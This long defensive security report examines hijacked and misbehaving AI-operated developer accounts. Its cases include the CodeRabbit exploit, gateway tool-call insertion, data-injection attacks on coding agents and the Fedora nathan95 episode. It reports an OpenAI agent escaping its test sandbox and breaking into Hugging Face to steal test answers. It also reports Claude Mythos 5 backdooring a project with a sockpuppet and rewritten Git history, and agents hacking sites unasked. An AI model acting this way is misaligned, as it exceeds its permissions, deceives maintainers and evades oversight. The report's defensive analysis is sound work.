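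The token was on that server because the agents needed it there. A developer who opens a pull request by hand can use the login on their own computer, but an agent that works unattended needs a credential that is always available. LiteLLM put that credential behind a master key for the whole deployment, so a single leaked configuration file was enough to reach it. A separate key for each user or agent, without permission to read the platform's stored secrets, would have limited the damage.

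Lending the owner's token to the agents was the more serious mistake, and it may be an easy one to make with an experimental tool. The developers probably thought of the token as a way to open pull requests. The agents didn't need its other permissions, so nothing in their daily work would have shown that it also controlled the company's releases.

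## Taking over the hosting, the model connection or the agent's input

The LiteLLM attacker copied the agents' GitHub token and used it to take over the company's releases. An attacker can also leave a token in place and make the agent, or the computer it runs on, use it on the attacker's behalf. The account then acts from its usual machine with its usual credential, so an alert for logins from new places won't go off.

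An attacker can hijack an agent through the machine or cloud account that runs it, the service that carries requests between it and its language model, or the text it reads. Control of one of these can lead to control of another. Researchers reached the production server of an AI review service by opening a pull request, and an intruder used a malicious dataset to get into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets.

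### CodeRabbit's production server

CodeRabbit sells an AI service that reviews pull requests. Customers install its GitHub App, whose bot comments on each proposed change. *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) describes how researchers at Kudelski Security ran their own code on CodeRabbit's production server in January 2025.

Besides using a language model, CodeRabbit ran dozens of conventional code checkers on the files in a pull request. One of them, Rubocop, checks Ruby programs and can load extra code named in its settings file. CodeRabbit used whatever settings file it found in the repository. Amiet signed up for a free trial and opened a pull request containing a settings file and some extra code, which the server ran during the review.

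CodeRabbit normally ran such tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment with little access to other systems, but it had deployed Rubocop outside the sandbox. Amiet's code could therefore read the server's environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts. These included the password to CodeRabbit's database, its keys for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and the private key of its GitHub App.

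Customers had installed the app more than 80,000 times and given it permission to change code, issues and pull requests. Anyone with the private key could copy private repositories, push commits or replace the files attached to a release. Amiet puts the number of exposed repositories at 1 million, the number CodeRabbit advertised as under review. He notes that this likely included repositories on GitLab and other hosts, so the number on GitHub was probably lower. Amiet used the key on only a couple of installations, to confirm that it worked.

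The app could not edit workflow files, which would have blocked the method the LiteLLM attacker used to steal the build pipeline's secrets. An attacker could still have looked for projects whose existing workflows ran repository code unsafely. Short token lifetimes would have helped much less, because an attacker with the private key could have obtained new tokens.

While the server was running Amiet's code, CodeRabbit's language model reviewed the same pull request and correctly identified a critical security risk. The system had no mechanism for passing that warning to the server.

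Amiet copied the private key from the server, but an attacker could have used it without copying it. CodeRabbit's software could request tokens from GitHub, and malicious code on the same server could have made the same requests. GitHub would have seen CodeRabbit's bot using a valid token from CodeRabbit's network. Keeping the key in signing hardware would have prevented the copying but not these requests, because the hardware normally signs whatever the machine sends it.

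New credentials don't help while the attacker's code is still running, since it can use those too, so it is safer to stop that code first. According to CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025), the company first disabled Rubocop, within an hour of the report, then replaced its secrets within three hours and moved Rubocop into the sandbox within twelve. It found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw maliciously.

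A second AI review service, Qodo, had a similar problem. *How We Exploited Qodo* (Amiet, 2026) describes how Amiet used a comment on a pull request to gain access to the production server of Qodo's GitHub App, with potential write access to customers' repositories. Amiet also obtained a key with administrator rights over Qodo's Amazon cloud account. An attacker with such a key could create new cloud logins or start new machines, so replacing the GitHub credentials alone would not have removed the attacker.

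### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure. Hugging Face did not yet know who was running the system. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI then said its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

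OpenAI had been testing the models on a set of hacking tasks, and Hugging Face concluded that the agent had broken in to steal the answers. The AI agent was the intruder, so no AI-operated developer account was hijacked in the sense used here. But the agent obtained the kind of access that many such accounts have, including write access through a GitHub App.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gives the fuller account. Its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agent escaped OpenAI's test environment and took over a code-testing service on another company's infrastructure, which it used as a base. It then submitted datasets with malicious settings to Hugging Face. Some datasets made the processing servers return local files, including secrets, and others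 made the servers run the agent's code.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives more of the steps. One stolen credential had administrator rights over several clusters, groups of servers managed together, because of a setup mistake. The agent also ran self-restarting programs on eleven servers and joined one of them to the company's private network with a stolen key.

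It also took a key that Hugging Face's systems used to sign identity tokens, which let it make valid tokens of its own. To stop this, a company has to replace the signing key and make its services reject everything signed with the old one, because cancelling the tokens already stolen would not stop the attacker from making more.

It was also difficult to work out which credentials to replace. The agent had disguised the data it sent out, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after decoding it. Replacing only the credentials found in the first search would have left the rest usable. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised servers, replaced the affected credentials, and began replacing credentials more widely as a precaution.

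In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said that its software supply chain, meaning its container images and published packages, "was verified clean". The agent had still got into the supply chain. Through a compromised GitHub App, it gained permission to change code and pull requests, and it opened a pull request to probe the build pipeline. In its review, Hugging Face found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes, and its published images and packages matched their expected digests, which are short fingerprints calculated from a file's contents.

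The agent therefore reached the supply chain but apparently did not alter it. A matching digest is good evidence that nobody swapped a finished file, and the search of the commits covers changes made before the file was finished. However, Hugging Face ran both checks itself, and noze points out that no outside investigator has confirmed them. The agent was also looking for test answers, and an intruder with the same access who wanted to plant malware might have altered the packages.

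### Context.ai and Vercel

In the spring of 2026, an attacker used Context.ai's AI agents to get into another company's internal systems. Context.ai had released an office suite in June 2025 whose agents made documents and could act in a user's other applications. The company's *Security Update* (2026) reports that an intruder entered its Amazon cloud environment in March. Context.ai hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down both the environment and the product.

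The shutdown ended the intruder's access to the machines, but by then the intruder had probably taken OAuth tokens belonging to some of the suite's users, and these still worked. At least one user was an employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for developers. The employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel itself was not a Context.ai customer.

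According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google account, then the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached Vercel's internal systems. The attacker listed and decrypted environment variables that customers had stored with Vercel. They obtained the values that customers had not marked as "sensitive", a setting that prevents anyone from reading a variable back later.

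An operator that hosts its agent on such a platform might well store a GitHub token in one of these variables. Vercel worked with GitHub, Microsoft, npm and Socket to confirm that nobody had compromised its own npm packages. But the stolen variables belonged to customers, some of whom presumably publish packages that this result doesn't cover.

Vercel says the incident began with the compromise of Context.ai, while Context.ai says that Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad permissions. Both seem to be right. If Vercel had blocked the grant, the intruder at Context.ai would have had no token for Vercel's Google Workspace, and the grant would have done less harm if Context.ai had kept its tokens safe.

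Context.ai learned of the stolen tokens only on 19 April, partly from information that Vercel supplied. Its users had therefore gone at least 19 days without a warning to revoke their grants. Outside services still accept stolen tokens after a cloud shutdown, although the theft can look finished because the operator no longer has any machine to investigate.

Vercel also warns customers that deleting a project or an account does not cancel the secrets stolen from it. It tells them to replace the secrets before deleting anything, presumably because a deleted project no longer shows which ones it held. The company closed the incident on 16 October, about six months after disclosing it.

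### Seized servers

Someone may also obtain an agent's server through a court order, a police search, a creditor's claim or theft. The following analysis of what they would get is based on how servers store secrets, not on an actual incident.

Encryption at rest keeps the data on a disk encrypted, so a person who removes the disk from a switched-off server cannot read it without the key. But programs normally need readable data, so a running server holds the disk's key in memory, along with any tokens the agent is using. This is why Amiet found CodeRabbit's secrets in readable form. Similarly, Vercel's attacker had reached a live system that could decrypt the stored variables, so they did not have to break the encryption.

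The operator of an unattended agent probably wants it to resume work after a server restart without waiting for somebody to type a disk passphrase. The server can restart this way if it fetches its disk key automatically, for example from a chip inside it or from the cloud provider. But then a person who takes the whole server may be able to switch it on and let it unlock its own disk.

| What somebody obtains | What disk encryption still protects |
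|---|---|
| A disk from a switched-off server | Everything on it, if the key is elsewhere |
| A switched-off server that needs a passphrase | Everything on its disk, until someone supplies the passphrase |
| A switched-off server that unlocks itself | Very little once it starts |
| A running server, or a copy of its memory | Nothing that the agent is using |
| Control of the cloud account | Nothing that the account has permission to decrypt |

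Physical removal is noticeable because the agent stops working. But many agents run on virtual machines, and a hosting company can copy a virtual machine's memory and disks without stopping it. In some countries an authority could order the company to make the copy and forbid it to tell the operator. The code host would see nothing unusual until somebody used the copied credentials, and perhaps not even then.

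If someone physically takes the server, the operator can end the danger by revoking the server's tokens from another computer, provided it can still log in. An operator that kept its password and login-code generator only on that server may be unable to revoke anything. If the server is still running under someone else's control, any new token sent to it will be exposed too, so the operator should move the agent to another host before issuing new tokens. Some hardware can encrypt a virtual machine's memory, and remote attestation can show an operator which software the machine is running. Both would reduce what a host could secretly read or change.

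### The service between the agent and the model

A coding agent works in a loop. Its software sends the model instructions and the conversation so far. The model returns either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as reading a file or running a command. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.

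Many organisations send this traffic through a model gateway, a service that gives their programs one address for several AI companies' models. The gateway holds the keys for those companies and tracks spending. Developers can run LiteLLM as a gateway. Encryption protects the connections on both sides of a gateway, but the gateway itself has to read the requests and replies to handle them.

Somebody with the administrator key to a model gateway can insert tool calls into a model's replies, according to an August 2026 finding. Suppose an agent is fixing a crash, and the model asks it to run the project's tests. The attacker adds a second request, to change one line in the release settings. The agent's software normally can't tell that only one of these requests came from the model, because AI companies don't usually sign their models' replies in a form it could check. The agent carries out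 both requests and may later commit the extra change with the fix.

The administrator may also be able to read everything the agent sends, including private code and any password that appears in a file or an error message.

The model could detect the extra action when the conversation history is sent back to it at the next step. But an attacker who can edit the replies can probably also edit the requests, and could remove the action before the request reaches the model. The AI company's records would then show an ordinary session, while the agent's own log would contain a tool call that the model never made. An operator could detect the attack by comparing the two logs, but only if it kept both and had a reason to look.

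On GitHub, the commit would appear to come from the right account, made with the right token on the agent's usual machine. Issuing a new GitHub token would not stop the attack, because the same agent would receive it and keep acting on the altered replies. The operator first has to replace the gateway's administrator key and remove any rules the attacker added to the gateway. It could also connect the agent directly to the AI company during the investigation. Then it should replace the GitHub token, since an inserted tool call might have read the old one.

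The damage depends on what the agent can do. If its GitHub token only allows comments, a call inserted by an attacker can't use that token to push code. A sandbox on the agent's machine restricts inserted calls as much as genuine ones. Safety rules inside the gateway are weaker protection, because the attacker may be able to use their key to switch the rules off.

An agent usually reads the address of its model service from a setting on its machine. An attacker who can change that setting can redirect the agent's traffic through their own server, so they may not need the key.

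### Comments that look like trusted data

Prompt injection means placing text where an agent will read it, so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The hidden comments that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub were attempts at this. The usual defences try to keep the operator's or user's instructions separate from data, such as the contents of an issue.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) describes a different attack, which does not alter the agent's instructions. For example, an operator tells an agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer has recommended in an issue. A stranger posts a comment, part of which is formatted to look like a separate comment from the maintainer. While carrying out the operator's request, the agent mistakes the stranger's fix for the maintainer's and applies it. A filter that looks for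 text telling the agent to disobey would find little in the comment.

The researchers describe the difference formally. Let *I* be the agent's instructions, *T* its trusted data (such as a comment author's name), *U* its untrusted data (such as the comment's text) and *A* the attacker's text, which always arrives inside *U*. The sign ≈ means the model produces almost the same output in both cases.

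- Instruction injection: model(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ model(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*)
- Data injection: model(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ model(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*)

Instruction injection makes the model treat the attacker's text as part of its instructions, while data injection makes it treat the text as a fact supplied by GitHub or one of its own tools.

The attack relies on delimiters, which are characters such as brackets and quotation marks that show where one piece of data ends and the next begins. Conventional software reads delimiters strictly. If a comment contains quotation marks, the software can mark them as ordinary text. This method, called escaping, has long helped to protect databases from similar attacks. A language model doesn't apply strict rules to delimiters and may treat even escaped or slightly wrong characters as real delimiters.

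Choi and colleagues tested six models on this weakness. The attack succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of trials with JSON, a common format for structured data, and in 33.3% to 100% with the structure of web pages. The wide range for web pages shows that the choice of model matters a lot.

They also demonstrated attacks on finished products. Three browser agents, Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser, clicked on things the attacker had chosen. Three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, ran malicious commands after attacks like the one in the maintainer example. In another attack, a pull request contained a fake result from one of the agent's tools, and the agent merged the request without reviewing the code. This is probably the most worrying result for a project that has given an agent the write role, because planted text leads directly to a merged change.

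Existing defences did badly against data injection. Some train the model to resist planted instructions, others screen the text beforehand, and others divide the work between two models. Against agents with the best defences, instruction injection succeeded in at most 0.7% of trials, while data injection succeeded in up to 50%, though some combinations did better. Developers who see only the 0.7% figure could easily believe that their agent is safe from planted text.

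Even a 0.7% success rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.993^100, or about 50%. Attempts on the same agent are unlikely to be fully independent, since a text that has failed once will often fail again, but an attacker can vary the text and easily open another issue.

All these rates come from tests in which the attacker knew how the agent's data was laid out, so they don't measure how often an attack on a real project would succeed. Assuming that knowledge is reasonable for many open-source projects, since some of the attackers that Nakibly and Babo found had evidently read the target's configuration. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the problems that Choi and colleagues reported to them, but Nanobrowser had not replied by the time the paper was published.

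GitHub records who wrote each comment. The confusion arises later, when the agent puts the author's name and the comment's text into the same block for the model to read. An operator could use conventional software to check each author's role with GitHub and pass on only comments from maintainers. This would stop a stranger from impersonating a maintainer, but the agent would miss useful reports from everyone else. The filter therefore suits an agent that applies fixes better than one that sorts new issues.

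Replacing the token doesn't stop the attacker in these cases, because they never held it. The planted comment is still in the issue, and the agent may read it again on its next run with the new token. The project has to remove the comment and undo anything the agent did after reading it.

### From an issue label to a release

*Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) examines a workflow in the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which an AI agent labelled new issues. A wrong label does little harm, but the paper shows how exploiting this workflow could lead to a backdoor in the next Codex release.

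Worty and Madder got in through prompt injection, then escaped from the agent's sandbox and read secrets from the memory of a running program. The last part of their chain used the build pipeline's cache, where jobs save files so that later jobs don't have to download or build them again. An attacker who controls a minor job can get malicious code into a release if that job can change cached files that a release job later uses. The chain led towards a backdoored version of Codex's npm package.

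To stop this attack, the project would have to clear the shared cache and keep release jobs from using files saved by less trusted jobs. Giving the labelling agent a weaker GitHub token would not be enough on its own if the agent's job could still write to the cache. Replacing the publishing credential would not be enough either, because the release job would use the new credential to publish the altered files, much as LiteLLM's pipeline signed and published the attacker's code.

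### Tools and permissions set in advance

An agent also reads settings and instruction files from the repository it works in. These files can set which extra tools it loads and which commands it may run without asking. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined such files in 2,660 public repositories with agent setups and found that 409 repositories (15.4%) either loaded a tool package without fixing its version or approved a broad range of commands in advance.

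Unpinned versions were the more common of the two, with 260 setups. The packages were MCP servers, programs that give an agent additional tools through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. About a quarter of the setups that used MCP servers had at least one that wasn't pinned to a specific version. Whoever publishes the next version of such a package may get code onto the agent's machine, and the agent also reads the tool's replies. An attacker who stole the publishing token for a small tool could therefore influence agents in many projects.

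In 165 setups, the agent had broad advance approval. This makes planted text more dangerous, because the agent can carry out a harmful command without asking for permission.

The study measured what the files declare and did not test whether anyone could exploit them. Some agents apply further restrictions that override a broad approval. Kapner and colleagues found that Claude Code still asks before running the dangerous options of one common file-search command, and they removed 62 findings as a result. Their sample also over-represents projects that advertise their agent tools, so the percentages may not apply to open source as a whole.

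An unattended agent needs some permissions in advance because nobody is there to approve each command, but its operator can limit them to the commands the task requires. For example, an agent that only needs to run one project's tests does not need permission to run arbitrary Python programs on the machine.

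## Telling a hijacked account from a faulty agent

When an AI-operated account with a good record starts closing other people's bug reports or arguing for a patch that makes no sense, the project's maintainers usually can't tell why. Somebody may have stolen the account's token, or the agent may be making mistakes after an update.

The right fix depends on the cause. Replacing a token locks out a thief who copied the old one, but it doesn't stop an agent from following a planted comment or a badly written instruction file. Reporting a theft that didn't happen also wastes time and may harm a volunteer who did nothing wrong.

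### Six explanations

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| A thief copied a credential | The code host recorded actions that are missing from the agent's own log |
| Somebody new controls the operator's business, domain or mailbox | A password reset, app transfer or new domain registration came shortly before |
| The agent followed planted text | The log shows the agent reading an outsider's text just before it acted |
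| A new model or setting changed the agent | Other accounts running the same product changed at the same time |
| The operator was careless | The log contains every action, and they follow from broad or vague instructions |
| The operator intended the harm | The instructions ask for it, or several false identities lead back to one operator |

Investigators could learn a lot by comparing the code host's record of what the account did with the operator's log of what the agent did, if the operator kept one. If an action appears only in the host's record, someone other than the agent probably used the credential. If it appears in both, investigators can check what the agent had just read and what its instructions were. They would also need the AI company's records to rule out a model gateway having altered the model's reply.

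The operator keeps the second record, the log, but is also one of the suspects. A careless operator could blame a thief and edit or withhold the log. A thief who controlled the agent's machine could edit it too. Signed action records would make such editing easier to detect. Without them, an outside project mostly has to rely on public behaviour and the operator's word.

### The Fedora account

Fedora is a Linux-based operating system assembled from thousands of separately developed projects. On 27 May 2026, Adam Williamson of Fedora's quality assurance team wrote to a contributor whose account, nathan95, seemed to be running an AI agent on Fedora's bug tracker, Bugzilla.

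Joe Brockmeier reported for the Linux news site LWN that the account's Bugzilla activity dates back to at least 2016, and that its holder had taken part in Fedora discussions since at least 2018 (available as AI News' *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere*, 2026). He had never been especially active.

In the Fedora mailing-list thread, Williamson described the agent's results as "kind of erratic". The account had assigned dozens of bugs to itself, although its holder apparently maintained none of the affected packages. It had closed some bugs as soon as a fix existed in the original project, before Fedora had included it. It had closed others as mistaken reports, sometimes with a comment that only restated what the user had written.

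Williamson then reviewed everything the account had done on Bugzilla in 2026. Its activity in January looked legitimate. The first suspicious actions were unexplained changes to one bug's severity and priority on 7 April, but Williamson's next sentence implies 27 April, so one date is presumably a typo. The account first assigned a bug to itself on 12 May and regularly acted suspiciously after that. AI Beat (2026) credits another contributor, Yanko Kaneti, with noticing the odd changes first.

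### A wrong fix in the installer

The most serious result was a change to Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora. In *efibootmgr*, harryfrecker (2026) reported on 20 May that Fedora 44 would not install on an Asus laptop. The installer had failed to create a boot entry, the record a computer uses to find the system it should start. The next morning nathan95 posted a link to a proposed fix, which made Anaconda preserve split_lock_detect, a Linux kernel startup option with no apparent connection to boot entries.

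The user tried the suggested option that day and got a different error. harryfrecker (2026), in *Installation of the system failed*, later thought the option had had some influence. Williamson's simpler explanation was that the installer removes any old boot entry named "Fedora" before creating a new one, so the error depended on whether an old entry existed. The changed error was a coincidence that seemed to confirm the wrong diagnosis. The real fault was probably in the laptop's firmware, the built-in software that starts it, and the installation worked after the user deleted some security keys there.

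Anaconda's developers raised objections to the patch but merged it. According to Williamson, AI-generated justifications "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix", but Martin Kolman, a member of the Anaconda team, said the replies had been a bit weird but plausible, with "no arguing or ignoring our questions". This is harder to guard against than pestering, which a project can stop with a ban, because reviewers normally want prompt and polite answers.

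The Context's *An AI Agent Ran Amok in Fedora* (2026) treats the case as proof that a legitimate old account can get past identity checks. That fits Bugzilla, where nathan95 had ten years of history. But the Anaconda patch came from a GitHub account, nathan9513-aps, and Kolman wrote that the team had thought it was dealing with "a new eager contributor". Plausible answers probably did more than reputation to get the patch merged.

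Version 45.5 of Anaconda, released on 26 May, included two of the account's changes. On 28 May, elsewhere in the Fedora thread, Kolman announced that the team had reversed them and suggested withdrawing the build. The corrected version, 45.6, followed on 2 June. The developers had therefore noticed and undone the changes within two days of the release. Tutorial of Life (2026) mistakenly dates the reversal to 2 June and counts seven days before anyone noticed.

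The wrong fix probably reached few ordinary users. Fedora 44 came with Anaconda 44.30, so Anaconda 45.5 was presumably meant for the next Fedora release, which was still in development.

### What the account holder said

Less than 90 minutes after his first message, Williamson reported that the account holder had replied privately, saying that his credentials had been compromised and that he was not behind the AI system. The account holder repeated this in a public message and said he had regained access to his GitHub and Fedora accounts. He named his official GitHub account and promised to mark anything he had personally verified with an invented word, "NATCIOS".

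Williamson noticed that this GitHub account was only an hour old. The recent emails also didn't read like the holder's earlier ones, and their headers, the technical details attached to each message, were fairly different. Williamson suspected that a language model had written the emails or helped with them, and listed three possibilities:

- The account holder was telling the truth and was back in control.
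- Nobody had stolen anything, and he had controlled the accounts and the agent throughout.
- An attacker still controlled his email and other accounts, and had written the messages.

Williamson did not feel qualified to choose between them, and apologised for any offence caused by raising the second.

The clues fit more than one explanation. Somebody who has just lost control of his accounts might well open a new one and write from a different device. The holder's mail program was set to Italian, so he might also have asked a language model for help with his English. An attacker could have done all of this too.

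The invented word doesn't help tell a hijacked account from a faulty agent, because anyone who has read the message can type it and a model can produce it when told to. On Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, one commenter on *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* suggested that a model would never produce such a word, but another told Google's Gemini to end every statement with it, and Gemini did.

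It is also unclear whether anyone was preparing an attack. Williamson found nothing that looked "outright *malicious*". Kolman replied that the early stage of an attack like the one on xz-utils could look very similar, since the attacker would begin with harmless changes. The choice of projects gives Kolman's point some support, because besides the installer, the linked accounts sent changes to a tool that handles administrator rights on the LXQt desktop and to openSUSE's command-line tool for building packages.

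But they also sent changes to an image viewer and an audio-effects program, which are less obvious targets. Somebody trying to gain trust quietly would be unlikely to start by taking over dozens of other people's bugs. The evidence seems to fit a badly supervised agent at least as well as a planned attack, though it doesn't show whose agent it was.

Nobody has publicly established who ran the agent, whether anyone stole a credential, or what the purpose was. It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* refers to "a hijacked contributor account", which goes further than the evidence. Linuxiac's *Fedora Account Compromise Raises AI Agent Supply Chain Concerns* more carefully calls the compromise "alleged" in its summary. Login records from before January and after April might show whether the same person was using the account. A contributor who had met the account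 holder could also have phoned him to test whether an attacker was writing his emails.

### What Fedora did without knowing the cause

Kevin Fenzi, another Fedora contributor, removed the nathan95 account from all its groups, which should have stopped it from reassigning or closing bugs. This was the right response whichever of Williamson's three possibilities was true. Restoring the account based on an email would have been dangerous if an attacker controlled the mailbox.

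The incident also revived a debate about two-factor authentication (2FA), which Fedora had discussed after the xz-utils attack without making it compulsory. In *Should we require 2FA for provenpackagers?*, Fedora's steering committee voted seven to none, with one abstention, to require it for provenpackagers, the experienced contributors who can change most of Fedora's packages. In its announcement, Fedora (2026) gave existing provenpackagers until 24 September to set up 2FA or lose their place in the group.

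This rule was sensible for such powerful accounts, but it might not have prevented the May incident. Fabio Valentini pointed out on the list that the disputed actions took place on Bugzilla and GitHub, which have their own logins. If the account holder had been running the agent himself, a second factor would have made no difference on any service.

### Hostile behaviour without a hijacker

An evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, shows that maintainers can no longer safely assume that false identities or attempts to hide evidence point to a human attacker. In August 2026, the institute disclosed that an agent had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project.

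According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), Anthropic's model spent 34 hours trying to backdoor the project. When challenged, it used a false second identity (a sockpuppet) to vouch for itself and rewrote Git history.

The xz-utils attack had also used supporters who were probably invented, but here a model invented them itself. A maintainer who saw only the two identities and the altered history could easily have concluded that a criminal group had taken over an account, when in fact the agent was being tested.

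Simpler cases support the same conclusion. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) quotes a New York Times report of at least four incidents that year in which OpenAI's AI hacked or tried to break into government and university websites without instructions to do so. In the May case, the user had asked only for simple data retrieval. PBS describes an assistant that was told to book a gym class and booked its user into classes several weeks further ahead than the rules were supposed to allow.

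An agent can also seem more independent than it is. *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026) relays a developer's report that an agent with an unknown owner published a personal attack on the developer after the developer rejected its code for a widely used Python library. The developer described the agent as acting autonomously, but a reader, Daniel Feenberg, objected that nobody could know this without seeing the prompt. The objection is sound, and it applies equally to the Fedora account.

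Harmful behaviour is therefore good evidence that a project should limit an account's access, but weak evidence that somebody has stolen it.

### Why the usual warning signs are weaker

Security teams often look for logins from new places, but this check is less reliable for agents. An agent usually runs on a rented server, and its address may change when the operator moves it to another machine or region. A thief can also rent a server from the same provider, which makes the login look less unusual. A project that receives the agent's code generally can't see login addresses, so it depends on the code host or the operator to check them.

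Unusual speed is weak evidence that an agent's account has been hijacked. On the installer bug, nathan95 proposed its fix 22 minutes after its first comment, which is quick but possible for a person. A stronger clue was the account's run of activity after being quiet since January. This suggested that someone had started using an AI agent, but didn't show whether it was the account holder or somebody else. If an agent already works every day, a sudden burst may only mean that its operator has given it a longer list of bugs.

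Many human maintainers tend to stay with software they know, so it would be odd for them to appear in unfamiliar projects. This is less unusual for a general coding agent, which works wherever its operator or customers send it. Kai Gritun's many pull requests, for example, appeared harmless. The combination of projects may be more informative than their number, but even that was ambiguous in the Fedora case.

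Changes to permissions are probably the most useful of these signals. A coding agent rarely needs to turn off branch protection, add an owner or create a new key, and the LiteLLM attacker had to disable the restrictions on releases. But such changes can be innocent. An operator may ask for wider access to support a new feature, and an agent with too much access may change a rule that is blocking its task. The signal also won't appear if the account's existing permissions are enough for the attacker, as they were for whoever controlled nathan95 on Bugzilla.

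Writing style helped Williamson because the account holder had left years of earlier messages to compare against. It is less useful for an agent, whose style comes largely from the product it runs on and can change when that product is updated. If a person's account suddenly reads like a language model, the most common reason is surely that the owner has started using one.

Bad patches from AI tools are also common. When someone asked on KDE Discuss how to notify the maintainers of Gwenview about a merge request, the reply was that "we're battling AI slop merge requests everywhere". Gwenview is the image viewer that was changed in the Fedora case, though this exchange may have concerned a different request. If most accounts that send bad patches belong to careless users, a bad patch alone is weak evidence that an account was stolen.

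### How many alarms would be false?

The tests of writing style come closest to measuring how often an alarm for a hijacked agent would be wrong, though neither measured it directly. About two-thirds of the commits that Horikawa and colleagues' best detector flagged were false alarms. With Ravich and Fire's model, reviewers would have had to read roughly the top 1% of the queue to catch the forged PHP commits. In a project with 1,000 commits a month, that would be about ten, which seems manageable.

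Hijacks are rare compared with ordinary working days, so even a fairly accurate alarm can be false most of the times it goes off. Suppose, for illustration, that a code host watches 1,000 AI-operated accounts every day and thieves hijack ten of them in a year. The alarm catches nine of the ten and goes off by mistake on 1% of normal days.

1,000 accounts × 365 days × 1% = 3,650 false alarms a year

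That is ten a day, and only about one alarm in 400 would be real. Security staff would probably soon stop investigating them carefully.

If two such signals were independent, requiring both would cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01%, or about 37 false alarms a year, and still catch about eight of the ten hijacks. Roughly one alarm in five or six would then be real. But the signals are unlikely to be independent, because a product update can change an agent's pace, style and choice of work on the same day, so the real share would be lower.

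An operator can make a hijacking easier to distinguish from a fault by recording planned changes in the monitoring system. If the agent moves to a new model on Monday, a change of style that day needs less investigation, but an unannounced change to the release rules still warrants a phone call. A thief could try to use a planned change as cover, so the operator should investigate any change in permissions, even if it coincides with an announced change.

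### Keeping the evidence

Deleting a suspected account can destroy the links between its actions. After the Fedora incident, nathan9513-aps appeared on GitHub as "ghost", the site's placeholder for every deleted account. Brockmeier judged it difficult, if not impossible, to reconstruct everything the agent had done there.

The pull requests were still public, but they no longer linked to a profile where someone could find the others. Williamson had found them through links on Bugzilla and had not yet looked for other activity. The deletion would have made any patch sent to a project that Bugzilla didn't mention much harder to trace. Williamson had intended to report the account to GitHub, so GitHub may have removed it, but the holder or an attacker could also have deleted it.

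Removing an account's roles is a better first step, because it limits the damage and leaves the history in place. A project that suspects stolen credentials should also ask the operator to revoke them at once. It can then save the following, before anyone deletes or cleans up anything:

- a list of the account's pull requests, reviews and comments, with links and times
- complete copies of the affected repositories, including any branches the account created
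- the audit log, and login records if the host or account holder will provide them
- emails with their full headers, which gave Williamson one of the few clues about who was writing
- the agent's instructions, settings and session logs, along with the AI company's record of the same session.

Early copies of a repository are especially useful if somebody later rewrites its history, as Claude Mythos 5 did. Git calculates each commit's identifier from its contents and the identifiers of the commits before it, so changing an old commit changes the identifier of every later commit built on it. Anyone with an earlier copy can then see where the two versions first differ.

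The agent's own records may disappear sooner. Many agents run on temporary machines that the hosting service erases when a task ends, and AI companies may keep logs for only a limited time. Asking the agent afterwards why it acted is a poor substitute, because a language model can give a convincing explanation that has little to do with what happened. Running the task again may also give a different result, particularly if the operator has changed the model. The operator should therefore copy the session log and note the exact model version before restarting or updating the agent.

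## Protecting the keys and the machine the agent runs on

Fedora's maintainers could restrict the nathan95 account only after it had closed other people's bugs and got a wrong fix into the installer. An operator can act earlier by limiting what an agent's credentials permit, where they can be used and which actions need a person's approval. Each later defence builds on the earlier ones and stops some attacks that they cannot.

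### Narrow permissions and a separate identity

The easiest defence against thieves is to give the agent less access. For example, an agent that works from its own fork needs only the read role on GitHub. Narrow permissions also limit the harm planted text can do, because an agent without publishing rights can't publish anything, whatever it reads.

GitHub built its own agent service this way. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, which GitHub (2026) put into public preview in June, an agent has read-only access by default. It outputs its proposed changes, and separate jobs with write access check them before applying them. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) lists "don't trust agents with secrets" among the design's four principles.

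The agent should also have its own identity, either a machine user or a GitHub App. GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps* recommends GitHub Apps over OAuth apps. If the agent uses a person's token instead, as LiteLLM's agents did, revoking the token also disrupts that person's work. Even if the agent has its own identity, a thief who steals its credentials gets whatever permissions it needs for its work, and an agent that makes releases needs a lot.

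### Short-lived tokens

An OAuth app's access token traditionally has no fixed expiry. In August 2026, GitHub introduced eight-hour access tokens for these apps, which come with a refresh token. Apps registered since then use the eight-hour tokens by default.

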